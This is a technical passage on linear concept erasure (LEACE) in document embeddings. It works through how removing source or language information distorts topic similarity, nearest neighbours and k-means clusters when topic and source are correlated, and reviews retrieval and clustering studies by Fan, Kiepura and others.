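With m sources, erasure removes at most m − 1 directions, and the same limit applies to the damage to the topic. For two sources, let a be the average topic mix of tweets, b the average topic mix of bills, and d = a − b. If tweets make up a share p of the collection, the residual-topic formula moves every tweet by −(1 − p)d and every bill by +pd, apart from a constant shared by all documents. The covariance matrix of the topic indicators falls by p(1 − p)ddᵀ, which has rank one, so erasing a binary source can reduce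 topic variance in only one direction, that of d.

The table shows a smaller case, with four topics and equal numbers of tweets and bills.

| Topic | Share of tweets | Share of bills | Difference d | Change for every tweet | Change for every bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 40% | 10% | +0.30 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Health | 10% | 40% | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Education | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
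| Defence | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tweet on immigration, the typical document, again moves inward, from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.85, 0.15, 0, 0). A bill on immigration, the atypical one, again moves outward, from the same starting point to (1.15, −0.15, 0, 0).

Documents on education also move, even though education is equally common in both sources, because the shift depends on a document's source and not its topic. A tweet on education moves from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (−0.15, 0.15, 1, 0), slightly towards health, and a bill on education moves slightly towards immigration.

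Because of the rank limit, erasure does not affect comparisons unrelated to d. For any linear score of the topic indicators, the share of variance lost is the squared correlation between that score and the source. This share is zero for education minus defence, 4.5% for immigration minus education, and 18% for immigration minus health, which is the maximum for any linear score in this collection.

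With 21 topics and two sources, 19 independent contrasts keep all their variance. Fewer contrasts are protected as the number of sources grows, and with 21 or more sources whose topic mixes differ enough, every contrast can lose some variance. When an outlet has only three articles, its topic mix is also largely due to chance. This may help explain why erasing the outlet did not improve retrieval when Fan and colleagues tested it on English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles each. They suggest merging similar outlets into broader groups, such as local and national newspapers, before erasure.

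### The correlation in the fitting sample

The ρ in these formulas is the correlation in the sample used to fit the eraser. The fitted eraser sends every document to Z − ρC with that same ρ, whatever collection the document comes from. If the correlation in a new collection is ρ′, its tweets average ρ′ − ρ after erasure and its bills average ρ − ρ′.

Suppose a researcher fits the eraser on a sample with ρ = 0.8 and applies it to a collection in which topic and source are unrelated. The topic number then averages −0.8 for the tweets and +0.8 for the bills, so erasure has created a strong relation between the topic number and the source.

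The opposite mismatch does not bias topic similarity. An eraser fitted on a sample with ρ = 0 removes only the second number and leaves exactly Z, even if topic and source are strongly correlated in the documents the researcher applies it to. A linear classifier could still guess the source of those documents better than chance, but only from their topics.

Holstege and colleagues deliberately created the harmful kind of mismatch by fitting gender erasers on biographies in which being a professor and being male were associated to a chosen degree, then testing them on biographies without that association. LEACE and orthogonal projection removed more of the covariance between embedding and profession when the association in the fitting sample was stronger. The two-number example shows the same pattern, since LEACE changes the covariance between embedding and topic from (1, ρ) to (1 − ρ², 0).

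By contrast, the Swiss court summaries that Fan and colleagues used have a correlation close to zero by design. For each pair of languages, the pooled sample contained 1,024 cases in both languages and 1,760 in only one, with the other version removed at random. Subject and language could therefore be related only by chance, so these data cannot be used to test how erasure performs under a strong correlation.

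Even when new documents come from the same population as the fitting sample, sampling error leaves some difference between the source means. According to an estimate by He and colleagues, the squared difference, measured in whitened coordinates, is roughly proportional to the number of embedding dimensions divided by the number of fitting documents. In their tests on photographs of faces, linear classifiers ranked a random image with the erased attribute above a random image without it in 54% to 55% of cases, where chance is 50%. The error was negligible in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), which used LEACE to remove a measure of spatial extent from a model's internal vectors. On held-out data, a linear regression could explain 90% of the measure's variance before erasure and practically none afterward. A larger fitting sample reduces this error,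 but it does not help if the sample has a different topic mix from the documents that the researcher wants to compare.

The relevant correlation is also strictly linear, so for a categorical source, only differences in average topic value matter. Suppose the topic is a position on a left–right scale, with tweets clustered at both ends and bills in the middle. If both sources have the same average position, ρ is zero and erasure causes no offset, even though the source strongly predicts how extreme a document is.

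### Estimating the correlation from labelled documents

Estimating ρ doesn't require topic labels for the whole collection. A researcher can draw a random subset from each source in the fitting sample, label the topics, and tabulate the topic shares by source. For a single topic, let β be its share in the first source minus its share in the second. If p is the share of documents from the first source and q is the share of documents on the topic, then

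ρ = β √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

This follows from dividing He and colleagues' formula for the covariance, p(1 − p)β, by the two standard deviations. Even if the subset contains equal numbers from each source and the fitting sample does not, p and q must refer to the fitting sample.

The distinction between β and ρ matters when the sources differ in size. In the 19,237 chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, a collapsed lung is the content to keep and the presence of a chest tube is the attribute to erase. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so β is 0.77. Only 7% of the images show a tube and 17% show a collapsed lung, which gives a ρ of 0.54. If the linear model holds, erasure removes 29% of the linear information about the diagnosis, while the offset between images with and without a tube is 77% of the gap between the two diagnoses. Images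 with a tube, the smaller group, shift by 71% of that gap and the others by only 6%. Likewise, in a collection of many bills and few tweets, the tweets would shift much further than the bills.

With many topics and two sources, the largest share of variance that erasure can remove from a linear topic score is V², the square of Cramér's V, a standard measure of association for tables of counts. V² is 0.18 in the four-topic example. Small labelled subsets overstate V². Even if topic and source are unrelated, it averages about (K − 1)/n for K topics and n labelled documents, or 0.05 for 21 topics and 400 documents. Estimates of how common a topic is in each source are also uncertain. With 200 labelled documents per source, the difference between 40% in one source and 10% in the other has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

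Broad topic labels can hide part of the correlation. Tweets and bills may devote equal shares to immigration, but if the tweets are about border security and the bills are about work visas, the source still predicts the content. When the labels don't capture such differences, the embedding still does, so an estimate of the correlation based on the labels is too low.

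## What happens to distances, cosines, neighbours and clusters

How the shift changes similarity depends on the measure. We can compute each measure exactly in the two-number example, where erasure reduces a document at (Z, C) to its residual topic Z − ρC.

The table compares an immigration tweet with one document of each kind at ρ = 0.8.

| Compared with an immigration tweet | Distance before | Distance after | Dot product before | Dot product after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
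|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another immigration tweet | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Immigration bill | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Health tweet | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.36 | 0 | −1 |
| Health bill | 2.83 | 0.4 | −2 | −0.04 | −1 | −1 |

### Distances and neighbours

Before erasure, the immigration tweet is as far from a bill on its own topic as from a tweet on the other topic. Some real embeddings come close to this. In the multilingual test in *Steering beyond Language*, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from a sentence to its translation was 85.6% of the distance to an unrelated sentence in the same language. In the example, a source loading about 0.93 times as long as the topic loading would give the same ratio. Erasure brings the tweet closer to the immigration bill than to the health tweet at every ρ below 1, because the distance to the bill falls to 2ρ while the distance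 to the health tweet stays at 2.

The distance to the health bill also falls, from 2√2 to 2(1 − ρ). Above ρ = 0.5 this is less than 2ρ, so the health bill is now closer than the immigration bill. In the raw embedding, the immigration bill differs from the tweet only in source, while the health bill differs in both source and topic. The health bill is therefore farther away, however long the source loading is, as long as the two loadings don't point in opposing directions.

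Suppose a researcher looks for the nearest bill to each tweet and the nearest tweet to each bill. Without noise, searching the raw embedding always returns a document on the right topic. After erasure at ρ = 0.8, the search returns the wrong topic for every typical document, and typical documents make up 90% of the collection. The search still works for atypical documents, such as an immigration bill, which is 1.6 from immigration tweets and 3.6 from health tweets.

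Erasure does less damage when a search covers the whole collection, because the nearest documents often share both topic and source. In a large collection with independent noise of standard deviation 0.3 in each original number, a document's nearest neighbour shares its topic more than 99.9% of the time before erasure and about 65% afterwards. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

These errors are easy to mistake for success. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) reports that multilingual embeddings cluster by language, which makes search results overrepresent one language. After the method suppresses language-related components, texts in different languages mix in a two-dimensional plot. In the example, erasure at ρ = 0.8 would produce a similar plot, but it would mix immigration tweets with health bills, which are on different topics.

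With more than two topics, a reversal requires a larger difference in topic mix between the sources. The relevant measure is the amount by which immigration is more common among tweets than bills, plus the amount by which health is more common among bills than tweets. If the topic loadings have equal length and are at right angles, an immigration tweet ends up closer to a health bill than to an immigration bill only if this sum exceeds 100 percentage points. In the earlier four-topic collection the sum is 60 points, and the immigration tweet stays closer to the immigration bill (0.42) than to the health bill (0.99). If immigration made up 70% of tweets and 10% of bills, and health the reverse, the sum would be 120 points and the tweet would be closer to the health bill.

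Erasure is more likely to distort comparisons between closely related topics. It shifts all tweets relative to all bills by the same vector, and that shift may be longer than the distance between two similar topics. A tweet on one topic can then end up closer to bills on the other topic than to bills on its own, even if most of the shift comes from differences in how often the sources cover other topics.

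### Dot products

Among documents on immigration, the residual topic averages 1 − ρ². The dot product of two erased documents on the same topic therefore averages (1 − ρ²)², or 0.13 at ρ = 0.8, and the average for documents on different topics is −0.13. The topic term alone would give 1 and −1. Before erasure, the averages are 1.64 and −1.64, because documents on the same topic tend to share a source, which adds to their similarity. Compared with the topic term alone, the contrast between topics is 64% larger before erasure and 87% smaller after it.

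The shrinkage changes rankings because it is uneven. After erasure, two immigration tweets have a dot product of 0.04, and two immigration bills 3.24. Every query on immigration therefore ranks immigration bills first, whether the query is a tweet or a bill. The sign of the dot product still correctly shows whether two documents share a topic. But for two typical documents, sharing a topic raises the dot product by only 0.08, so small differences in other content can outweigh it.

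The correlation between the dot product and the topic match (+1 for the same topic, −1 for different topics) is a fairer test, since it ignores uniform shrinkage. For random pairs of documents, it is 1 − ρ² after erasure. Before erasure, with perpendicular loadings and a source loading g times as long as the topic loading, it is

(1 + g²ρ²) / √(1 + g⁴ + 2g²ρ²)

| Embedding | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
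|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, source loading as long as topic loading | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Raw, source loading twice as long | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Erased | 1 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

By this test, erasure improves the dot product up to a correlation of ρ ≈ 0.47 if the loadings are equally long, and up to ρ ≈ 0.64 if the source loading is twice as long. Even if the source loading is far longer, the limit is only 0.71. Above the limit, erasure introduces more error than it corrects, and the limit is lower when the source signal is weaker.

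The raw embedding scores well at high ρ partly because documents from the same source are more likely to share a topic. Relying on source gives misleading similarities for documents whose topic is atypical of their source, and it would not help in a new collection where source and topic are uncorrelated.

### Cosines and unit length

The cosine of two single numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. Erasure doesn't change the sign of a document's topic number when ρ is below 1, so in one dimension the cosine identifies same-topic pairs perfectly, even at ρ = 0.8.

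Real embeddings encode much more than topic and source. Suppose a third number records a text's tone, with +1 for critical and −1 for supportive, and is independent of topic and source. LEACE leaves this number unchanged. At ρ = 0.8, topic accounts for 4% of an embedding's squared length after erasure in typical documents and 76% in atypical ones. If erasure had removed only the source, topic and tone would each account for half in every document.

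After erasure, a critical immigration tweet has a cosine of 0.92 with a critical health bill and 0.65 with a critical immigration bill, compared with −0.33 and 0.33 in the raw embedding. The order reverses above ρ ≈ 0.64, a higher threshold than for Euclidean distance. The threshold falls towards 0.5 as the documents agree on more independent attributes.

A component that all embeddings share has the same effect as a tone that all documents share. LEACE preserves the overall mean embedding, so any such component survives erasure. At ρ = 0.8, a shared component at right angles to the topic loading reverses the cosine order if it is more than 0.42 times as long as that loading.

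Many search systems rescale embeddings to unit length, and a researcher may do so again after erasure. Distance, cosine and dot product then all give the same ranking that the cosine gave before rescaling. The dot product no longer favours atypical documents for having longer embeddings. But rescaling cannot restore the lost balance between topic and tone, because it multiplies all the numbers in an embedding by the same factor.

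Rescaling to unit length also undoes part of the erasure. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, proves that rescaling to unit length and stretching the axes by unequal amounts generally give a different result if their order is swapped. Similarly, rescaling after a projection may not preserve the projection's properties. In the one-dimensional example, rescaling moves every immigration document to +1 and every health document to −1, so the topic number again averages 0.8 among tweets and −0.8 among bills. With tone included, the averages are 0.09 and −0.09. In both cases the means for tweets and bills differ, so linear guardedness no longer holds.

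### Clusters

The k-means algorithm chooses clusters to minimise the squared distances between documents and their cluster centres. This is equivalent to maximising the variance between clusters. For two clusters in the erased one-dimensional data, there are two serious candidates. A split by topic has centres at ±(1 − ρ²) and a between-cluster variance of

(1 − ρ²)²

The alternative puts one atypical group, such as the immigration bills, in a cluster of its own and everything else in the other. Its between-cluster variance is

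(1 − ρ)(1 + ρ)² / (3 + ρ)

The two are equal when ρ² + 2ρ − 2 = 0, which gives ρ = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73. Above this value, isolating an atypical group is the better solution by the algorithm's criterion.

Fan and colleagues measure clustering quality partly by purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. At ρ = 0.8, isolating the immigration bills puts 5% of the documents in one pure cluster and leaves all the health documents and immigration tweets in the other, for an overall purity of 0.55. Adding a third cluster isolates the health tweets but doesn't raise purity. A fourth cluster is needed to separate the two large typical groups.

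On the raw embedding, splits by topic and by source are equally good when the loadings have the same length. Purity is 1 for the topic split and 0.90 for the source split, because 90% of the documents in each source share a topic. The source split is better when the source loading is longer, but purity is at least 0.90 with either split.

K-means improves an initial guess step by step and may stop at a solution that is not the best. It can stop at the topic split for every ρ below 1. Above the threshold, the common practice of running k-means from several starting points and keeping the result with the best objective value makes the worse topic clustering more likely.

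Other content can determine the clusters at lower correlations. If the tone loading is h times as long as the topic loading, splitting by tone gives a between-cluster variance of h². After erasure, this is larger than the variance from splitting by topic whenever h exceeds 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.8, the tone loading only has to be more than 0.36 times as long as the topic loading.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the benefit of erasure with clusters that contain a more even mix of sources. If topic and source are correlated, an even mix is the wrong target. At ρ = 0.8, a correct immigration cluster would be 90% tweets. The large cluster that k-means finds after erasure is 53% tweets and looks well balanced, but it is almost evenly split between the two topics.

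### Comparisons between sources

Researchers often pool collections to compare them. A political scientist might ask whether senators give immigration more attention on Twitter than in legislation, and could measure attention by the average dot product between each source's documents and a reference text on immigration. After erasure, the two averages are equal regardless of what the senators wrote about.

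This follows from guardedness, which requires every source to have the same mean embedding. *LEACE* lists an equivalent condition, that every linear classifier satisfies the fairness criterion of statistical parity, which here means that its average output is the same for every source. This is the purpose of erasure when a classifier should ignore gender, but a comparison of sources is meant to measure differences in average output, and the eraser has set those differences to zero.

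Counting documents by the sign of the erased number can preserve some of the difference between tweets and bills. At ρ = 0.8 without noise, 90% of tweets and 10% of bills still fall on the immigration side, which matches the true difference of 80 percentage points. With the noise level used above, the shares are about 63% and 37%, so the measured difference falls to 26 points.

Comparisons within a source are safer. For example, subtracting each source's mean preserves changes in senators' tweets over time. To compare tweets with bills, the researcher needs another measure, such as topic labels on a random sample from each source. Raw embeddings cannot serve this purpose because the difference between their means reflects source as well as topic.

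### Why similarity is more exposed than a retrained classifier

Researchers commonly check an eraser by training a classifier to recover the topic from the erased embeddings. In the noise-free example, such a classifier makes no errors at any ρ below 1, but at ρ = 0.8, 90% of nearest-neighbour searches across sources return the wrong topic on the same embeddings.

When scores are noisy, retraining no longer hides the problem completely. He and colleagues assume that a linear score is normally distributed with equal variance in all four combinations of topic and source, and that it separates the topics by Δ standard deviations within each source. Guardedness then changes the separation to (1 − β)Δ between typical documents from different sources and (1 + β)Δ between atypical ones, where β is the difference in the topic's share between the sources. If β = 0.8 and a score ranks a random immigration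 document above a random health document from the same source 95% of the time, it ranks a random immigration tweet above a random health bill about 63% of the time, and a random immigration bill above a random health tweet nearly 100% of the time.

The choice of range can also change the similarity between embeddings, even though it makes no difference to a linear model refitted without a penalty, as Holstege and colleagues prove. Let F be the invertible map from the outputs of one projection to the outputs of another with the same kernel. If a model uses coefficients θ on the first set of embeddings, the coefficients (F⁻¹)ᵀθ give identical predictions on the second.

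A penalty on large coefficients breaks the equivalence, because θ and (F⁻¹)ᵀθ generally differ in length. When Holstege and colleagues weakened the penalty in tests on biographies, the differences between erasers became indistinguishable from zero. He and colleagues found a similar match on chest X-rays. LEACE and SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues designed to protect a chosen label, differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear models.

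The equivalence also fails if the model stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues erased gender from a model's representations of biographies covering 28 professions, then measured how accurately the model predicted the profession. With the last layer unchanged, accuracy was 81.1% after LEACE and 78.4% after orthogonal projection. With the last layer retrained, it was 81.6% and 81.5% respectively. Both projections had the same kernel, so the 2.7-point gap with the unchanged layer came from their different ranges.

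The range can have a much larger effect on the geometry. Holstege and colleagues tested a subset of biographies in which nine in ten followed the association between being a professor and being male (ρ = 0.8). LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance between embedding and profession, while orthogonal projection kept only 0.1%. The two-number example predicts 8% for LEACE.

The theorem is about predictions, but its limits also apply to similarity, which behaves like a fixed model. The dot product of an erased document Px and an erased query Pq is a linear score of Px with coefficients Pq, and these coefficients are not refitted to the topic.

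In the three-number example, the range can change a ranking if tone takes the values ±0.7. At ρ = 0.8, after LEACE, a critical immigration tweet is 1.6 away from a critical immigration bill and 1.4 away from a supportive immigration tweet, so the supportive tweet is closer. Orthogonal projection shortens the distance to the bill to 1.25 and leaves the distance to the supportive tweet at 1.4, so the bill is closer. A linear classifier refitted without a penalty would make identical predictions from either version of the data.

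A similar conflict arises in recommender systems. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, conclude that cosines can be arbitrary in models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two vectors. Multiplying each number in the user vectors by its own factor, and dividing the matching number in the item vectors by the same factor, leaves every prediction unchanged but can change the cosines between items. In one extreme case, a choice of factors makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

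Bouhsine replies that the problem comes from training rather than from the cosine. If training keeps all vectors at unit length, as it does for many sentence-embedding models, the arbitrary factors cannot arise. This defence covers only the model's original embeddings. An eraser fitted afterwards can stretch some directions and shorten others, and the model's training does not constrain how it does so.

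Mahalanobis distance rescales the erased embeddings so that every remaining direction has the same variance. This removes the dependence on the range, so any two projections with the same kernel give identical distances. However, it also amplifies directions that contain mostly noise, and it doesn't undo the shift in the topic. In the two-number example, it multiplies all positions by the same factor, so the immigration tweet is still closer to the health bill than to the immigration bill whenever ρ exceeds 0.5.

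## Tests on document retrieval and clustering

In the two-number example, erasure helps most when the source signal is strong and the correlation ρ between topic and source is low. Once ρ passes roughly 0.5, erasure can do more harm than good. Fan and colleagues tested erasure on real documents by applying LEACE to ten embedding models, with 23 million to 560 million parameters, and comparing clustering and retrieval before and after.

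### Documents and measures

For clustering, Fan and colleagues used texts from the Comparative Agendas Project, whose researchers label policy documents with a shared list of topics. The sample contains 1,304 summaries of congressional bills, 598 executive orders and 1,309 newspaper articles, on 21 topics. They erased the source, ran k-means with 21 clusters and compared the clusters with the topic labels using purity and the adjusted Rand index. The index measures how often the clusters and the labels agree on whether two documents belong together. Random clusters score 0 on average, and a perfect match scores 1.

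The retrieval tests used documents that describe the same event. One collection contains summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia, the legal database LexisNexis and the online archive Oyez. Another contains the Swiss court summaries in German, French and Italian, and a third has 444 pairs of news articles, each with one article in English and one in Spanish, German or Chinese. Each document in a pair served as a query. Recall@1 is the share of queries whose nearest document in the pool is the partner, and Recall@10 is the share whose partner is among the nearest ten.

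Fan and colleagues fitted each eraser on the paired documents and any unpaired ones from the same sources. They gave LEACE the embeddings and source labels, but no information about topics or pairings. They then applied the eraser to the same documents, so the embeddings they scored had the same mean for every source.

### Gains from erasure

No score fell in any of these tests, and many rose a great deal. The table shows some of the largest and smallest changes.

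| Documents | Measure | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court, German and Italian | Recall@1 | E5-large | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| Swiss court, German and Italian | Recall@1 | MiniLM | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Swiss court, French and Italian | Recall@1 | Nomic-v2 | 0.968 | 0.979 |
| Supreme Court, Oyez and Wikipedia | Recall@1 | E5-base | 0.371 | 0.737 |
| Supreme Court, LexisNexis and Oyez | Recall@1 | MiniLM | 0.651 | 0.693 |
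| News, English and other languages | Recall@1 | E5-small | 0.318 | 0.554 |
| Bills and newspapers | Purity | GIST-small | 0.380 | 0.549 |
| Executive orders and newspapers | Purity | E5-small | 0.289 | 0.290 |

E5-large is multilingual, and its embeddings evidently contained enough information to match a German summary with its Italian translation, but the language signal had masked that information in most searches. MiniLM is not multilingual. It had never learned how German and Italian correspond, and erasure could not add that information.

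The policy clusters improved less. The adjusted Rand index for GIST-small on bills and newspapers rose from 0.171 to 0.328, so the clusters still differed considerably from the topic labels. Random clusters of the same size would have a purity of about 0.09.

Fan and colleagues also found that the Supreme Court summaries that changed most were generally short texts that stated the ruling and gave few facts about the case. Longer summaries with facts, context and quotations changed least. A short text has less content to match on, so the style of its source probably has more influence on its similarity to other texts.

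### The strength of the source signal

The gains were larger where the source accounted for more of the variation in the embeddings. For each retrieval setting, Fan and colleagues calculated the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. This share correlated at 0.79 with the percentage improvement in Recall@1. The two-number example predicts this relation, because a longer source loading distorts the raw similarities more and gives erasure more to correct. However, percentages exaggerate gains that start from a low score. MiniLM improved by more than 600% on German and Italian summaries, but 98% of its searches still failed.

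Erasure helps little when the source signal is weak or the model already performs well. Fan and colleagues tested erasure on a strong multilingual model, using 28 tasks that require finding a sentence's translation. Scores changed by less than 0.01 on 15 of the tasks, and no score fell by more than 0.01. Erasing outlet information from the English-only news articles did not improve results.

In an earlier study, *Language Concept Erasure for Language-invariant Dense Retrieval*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) found mixed results for LEACE, which they used as a baseline for multilingual search on two collections. CLEF has 133 English queries and 241,000 documents in French, German and Italian. LAReQA has questions and answers, each available in 11 languages. The table gives nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

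| Search model | CLEF, before | CLEF, after LEACE | LAReQA, before | LAReQA, after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPR | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.317 | 0.387 |
| mContriever | 0.461 | 0.488 | 0.373 | 0.442 |
| LaBSE | 0.442 | 0.446 | 0.640 | 0.620 |

mDPR's mean average precision on CLEF fell from 0.202 to 0.189. LaBSE's developers trained it on millions of translation pairs, and its embeddings contained a weaker language signal even before erasure. A linear classifier identified a text's language from them 82% of the time, compared with 98% for the other two models. This may be why LEACE did not improve LaBSE's results on LAReQA.

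Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results were more positive. Developers typically train search models on data resembling the standard benchmarks, so performance there may already be close to its limit. Search also compares a short query with a longer document, while their tests compare documents with each other. Differences between the collections may also explain the results. CLEF contains no English documents, so a preference for the query's language has less opportunity to affect the results. Its documents are also not translations of one another, so the three languages may cover different subjects, in which case erasure would also shift the topic.

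Huang and colleagues obtained better results by building erasure into training. Their method penalises correlation between the embeddings and the language labels while the model learns to rank English documents. It raised the scores of all three models on both collections; LaBSE's score on LAReQA, for example, rose from 0.640 to 0.652. Unlike a fixed projection, training can rearrange the remaining content as the language signal weakens.

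*LANGSAE EDITING* had more success than Huang and colleagues had with LEACE. Its test pool contained 488 passages, each in ten languages. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It switches off the features that are active in nearly every text of a given language, then converts the result back into an embedding. Average nDCG@20, the same score for the first 20 results, rose from 0.536 to 0.653, whereas removing the leading principal components raised it only to 0.539. For Chinese queries, the average number of irrelevant Chinese passages among the first 20 results fell from 17.0 to 5.3.

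Erasing information about a caption's language can have almost no effect on matching captions to images. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports that LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying a caption's language from at least 99% to chance. The success rate for finding the right caption for an image changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, about as much as after removing 12 random directions. This would be expected if each search covers captions in a single language, because the language component would then be the same for every candidate and have little influence on which one ranks first.

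### Erasers applied to unrelated benchmarks

Fan and colleagues worried that erasure might remove useful information that their own tests would miss, so they applied two erasers to standard benchmarks without refitting them. One eraser had been fitted on bills and newspapers, and the other on Supreme Court summaries. The benchmarks were five legal search tasks, three news search tasks and eight tasks that compare the model's similarity scores with human ratings. Across two embedding models, no score fell by more than 0.009, and the largest gain was 0.021.

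These results suggest that erasure does little general damage, but they provide little evidence about bias from a correlation between topic and source. Each eraser removes only one of several hundred dimensions. If all the documents in a benchmark resemble a single source, erasure also shifts their topic component by the same vector, which doesn't affect the distances between their embeddings. The bias appears when a researcher compares documents from the sources used to fit the eraser and those sources cover different topics, a case that none of the 16 benchmarks tests.

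Fan and colleagues compared LEACE with removing the first principal component. On the Supreme Court summaries, removing the component worked as well as LEACE for the E5 models but was unreliable for others. With GIST-small on LexisNexis and Wikipedia, Recall@1 was 0.261 without erasure, 0.325 after LEACE and 0.254 after removal of the first component. On the legal benchmarks, scores fell sharply. Removing the first component of the policy texts lowered E5-base's score from 0.915 to 0.012 on a task about corporate lobbying.

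*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, a later study by Anna Kiepura and colleagues, including Fan, casts doubt on whether the loss of one direction caused this collapse. It used the same five legal tasks and found that removing a single component generally had little effect. Even principal-component erasers broad enough to match a 32-direction method reduced the average score by only 0.006 to 0.017. The two studies used different E5 models, but both tested MiniLM with components from the policy texts. The near-zero scores in the earlier study may therefore be due to how Fan and colleagues applied the projection.

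### Erasers fitted without source labels

Kiepura and colleagues wanted to know whether erasure can work when nobody has recorded the source. They used six collections: the five kinds of text already described, including the tweets and bill summaries from the opening example, and articles of Swiss federal law in three languages. They compared three methods that need no source labels:

- Remove the first principal component.
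- Run k-means on the embeddings, and give LEACE the cluster labels in place of the source labels.
- Train a sparse autoencoder, select the 32 features most closely associated with those clusters, and use LEACE to erase the embedding's positions along the corresponding directions.

Kiepura and colleagues used LEACE with the true source labels as the reference. They fitted every eraser on one part of each collection, usually half, and tested it on the rest. To measure how much information about the source remained, they trained new classifiers on the erased embeddings and calculated the AUC. With two sources, this is the probability that the classifier ranks a random document from one source above a random document from the other. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With three sources, they averaged the AUCs for separating each source from the other two.

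The table gives results for E5-small on the Swiss court summaries in three languages and the policy texts from three sources. The last row shows results for removing the leading 20 to 23 principal components, the number needed to change the embeddings as much as the sparse autoencoder method does.

| Eraser | Swiss: linear AUC | Swiss: neural network AUC | Swiss: Recall@10 | Policy: linear AUC | Policy: purity |
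|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.492 | 1.000 | 0.242 |
| First principal component | 0.906 | 0.997 | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.318 |
| LEACE with cluster labels | 0.577 | 0.924 | 0.969 | 0.879 | 0.320 |
| LEACE with true labels | 0.577 | 0.923 | 0.969 | 0.658 | 0.352 |
| LEACE with 32 autoencoder directions | 0.615 | 0.838 | 0.916 | 0.713 | 0.263 |
| 20 to 23 principal components | 0.600 | 0.817 | 0.882 | 0.687 | 0.215 |

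The results for LEACE with true labels confirm that Fan and colleagues' gains do not depend on scoring the documents they used to fit the eraser. For E5-small on the policy texts, purity rose from 0.242 to 0.352 on unseen documents, compared with a rise from 0.237 to 0.356 in the earlier study.

On the Swiss summaries, the clusters matched the three languages almost perfectly, so LEACE produced practically the same eraser from cluster labels as from true labels. Whether clusters can replace true labels depends on the embedding model. For Supreme Court summaries from Oyez and LexisNexis, the first principal component captured 98% of the source direction in E5-small's embeddings but only 5% in MiniLM's. MiniLM's clusters had almost no relation to the source, and erasing them left the source as easy to detect as before.

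Erasure without labels could also remove the topic. K-means finds the groups that differ most, whether they differ in source or in topic. If most tweets concern immigration and most bills concern health, the clearest split separates immigration tweets from health bills, and an eraser fitted to that split would target both source and topic.

### Recoverability and usefulness

A lower AUC did not reliably go with better retrieval or clustering. Removing one principal component from the Swiss embeddings nearly doubled Recall@10, even though a linear classifier could still identify the language most of the time. In another test, Kiepura and colleagues removed the 32 autoencoder directions by orthogonal projection, and Recall@10 rose from 0.492 to 0.894 while the linear AUC stayed at 0.998.

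These outcomes can differ because similarity depends on the length of the source component, while a classifier can use the component as long as it is consistent. A small, regular difference between German and French embeddings has little effect on cosine similarity, but a classifier can give that difference a large weight and identify the language from it.

Stronger erasure sometimes made the embeddings less useful. On the policy texts, the sparse autoencoder method left less information about the source than the cluster-based method, but its purity was lower (0.263 versus 0.320). Removing 20 or 21 principal components reduced the linear AUC further and gave a purity of 0.215, below the 0.242 of the original embeddings. The autoencoder method's purity varied considerably between runs and averaged 0.284 in a second set.

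The same pattern appeared when Kiepura and colleagues repeated the test with all ten embedding models. On the policy texts, the autoencoder method reduced the linear AUC by an average of 0.257 but raised purity by only 0.003, and it lowered purity for five models. The cluster-based method reduced the AUC by 0.109 and raised purity by 0.123.

The number of directions removed probably explains much of this loss. With three sources, LEACE with true labels removes two directions. The broader methods remove 20 or more, and the differences among 21 topics span at most 20 dimensions. If topics account for much of the variation that remains after the source, the leading principal components will contain much of the topic information. Removing those components then erases topic information even if topic and source are uncorrelated.

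### What neural networks can still recover

Linear erasure leaves a strong nonlinear signal in document embeddings. After LEACE with true labels, a small neural network separated German from French court summaries with an AUC of 0.961, French from Italian with 0.883, and Oyez from LexisNexis summaries of Supreme Court cases with 0.874. Linear classifiers had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.63 on the same tasks. These exceed 0.5 because of sampling error, since the test documents were not in the sample used to fit LEACE.

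In the noise-free two-number example, a nonlinear method can recover the source after erasure only if topic and source are correlated. Topic and language are uncorrelated in the Swiss summaries, because Kiepura and colleagues included each court decision in all three languages. Correlation therefore cannot explain why the neural network still reached an AUC of 0.923 on the three-language collection. If language only added a fixed vector to each embedding, removing that vector would leave the three languages with the same distribution, and no classifier could do better than chance. The AUC is therefore evidence against a purely additive model. Language must also affect the spread of the embeddings, or the directions in which different topics move them.

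Recall@10 for German and French rose from 0.324 to 0.964, even though the neural network could still tell the languages apart almost perfectly. The remaining nonlinear signal may not matter much to a researcher who only wants to match documents, but it would matter to someone who needs to hide the source, such as a company that wants to prevent a later model from using an author's gender.

### Topic mixes in the test collections

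Whether these experiments test for bias depends on how much the topic mix differs between sources, and in most of the retrieval collections it hardly differs. The Swiss summaries, the LAReQA questions and the passages in *LANGSAE EDITING* are parallel by design, so ρ is zero or close to zero for any topic. Fan and colleagues' English and non-English news articles are paired by event, with much the same effect.

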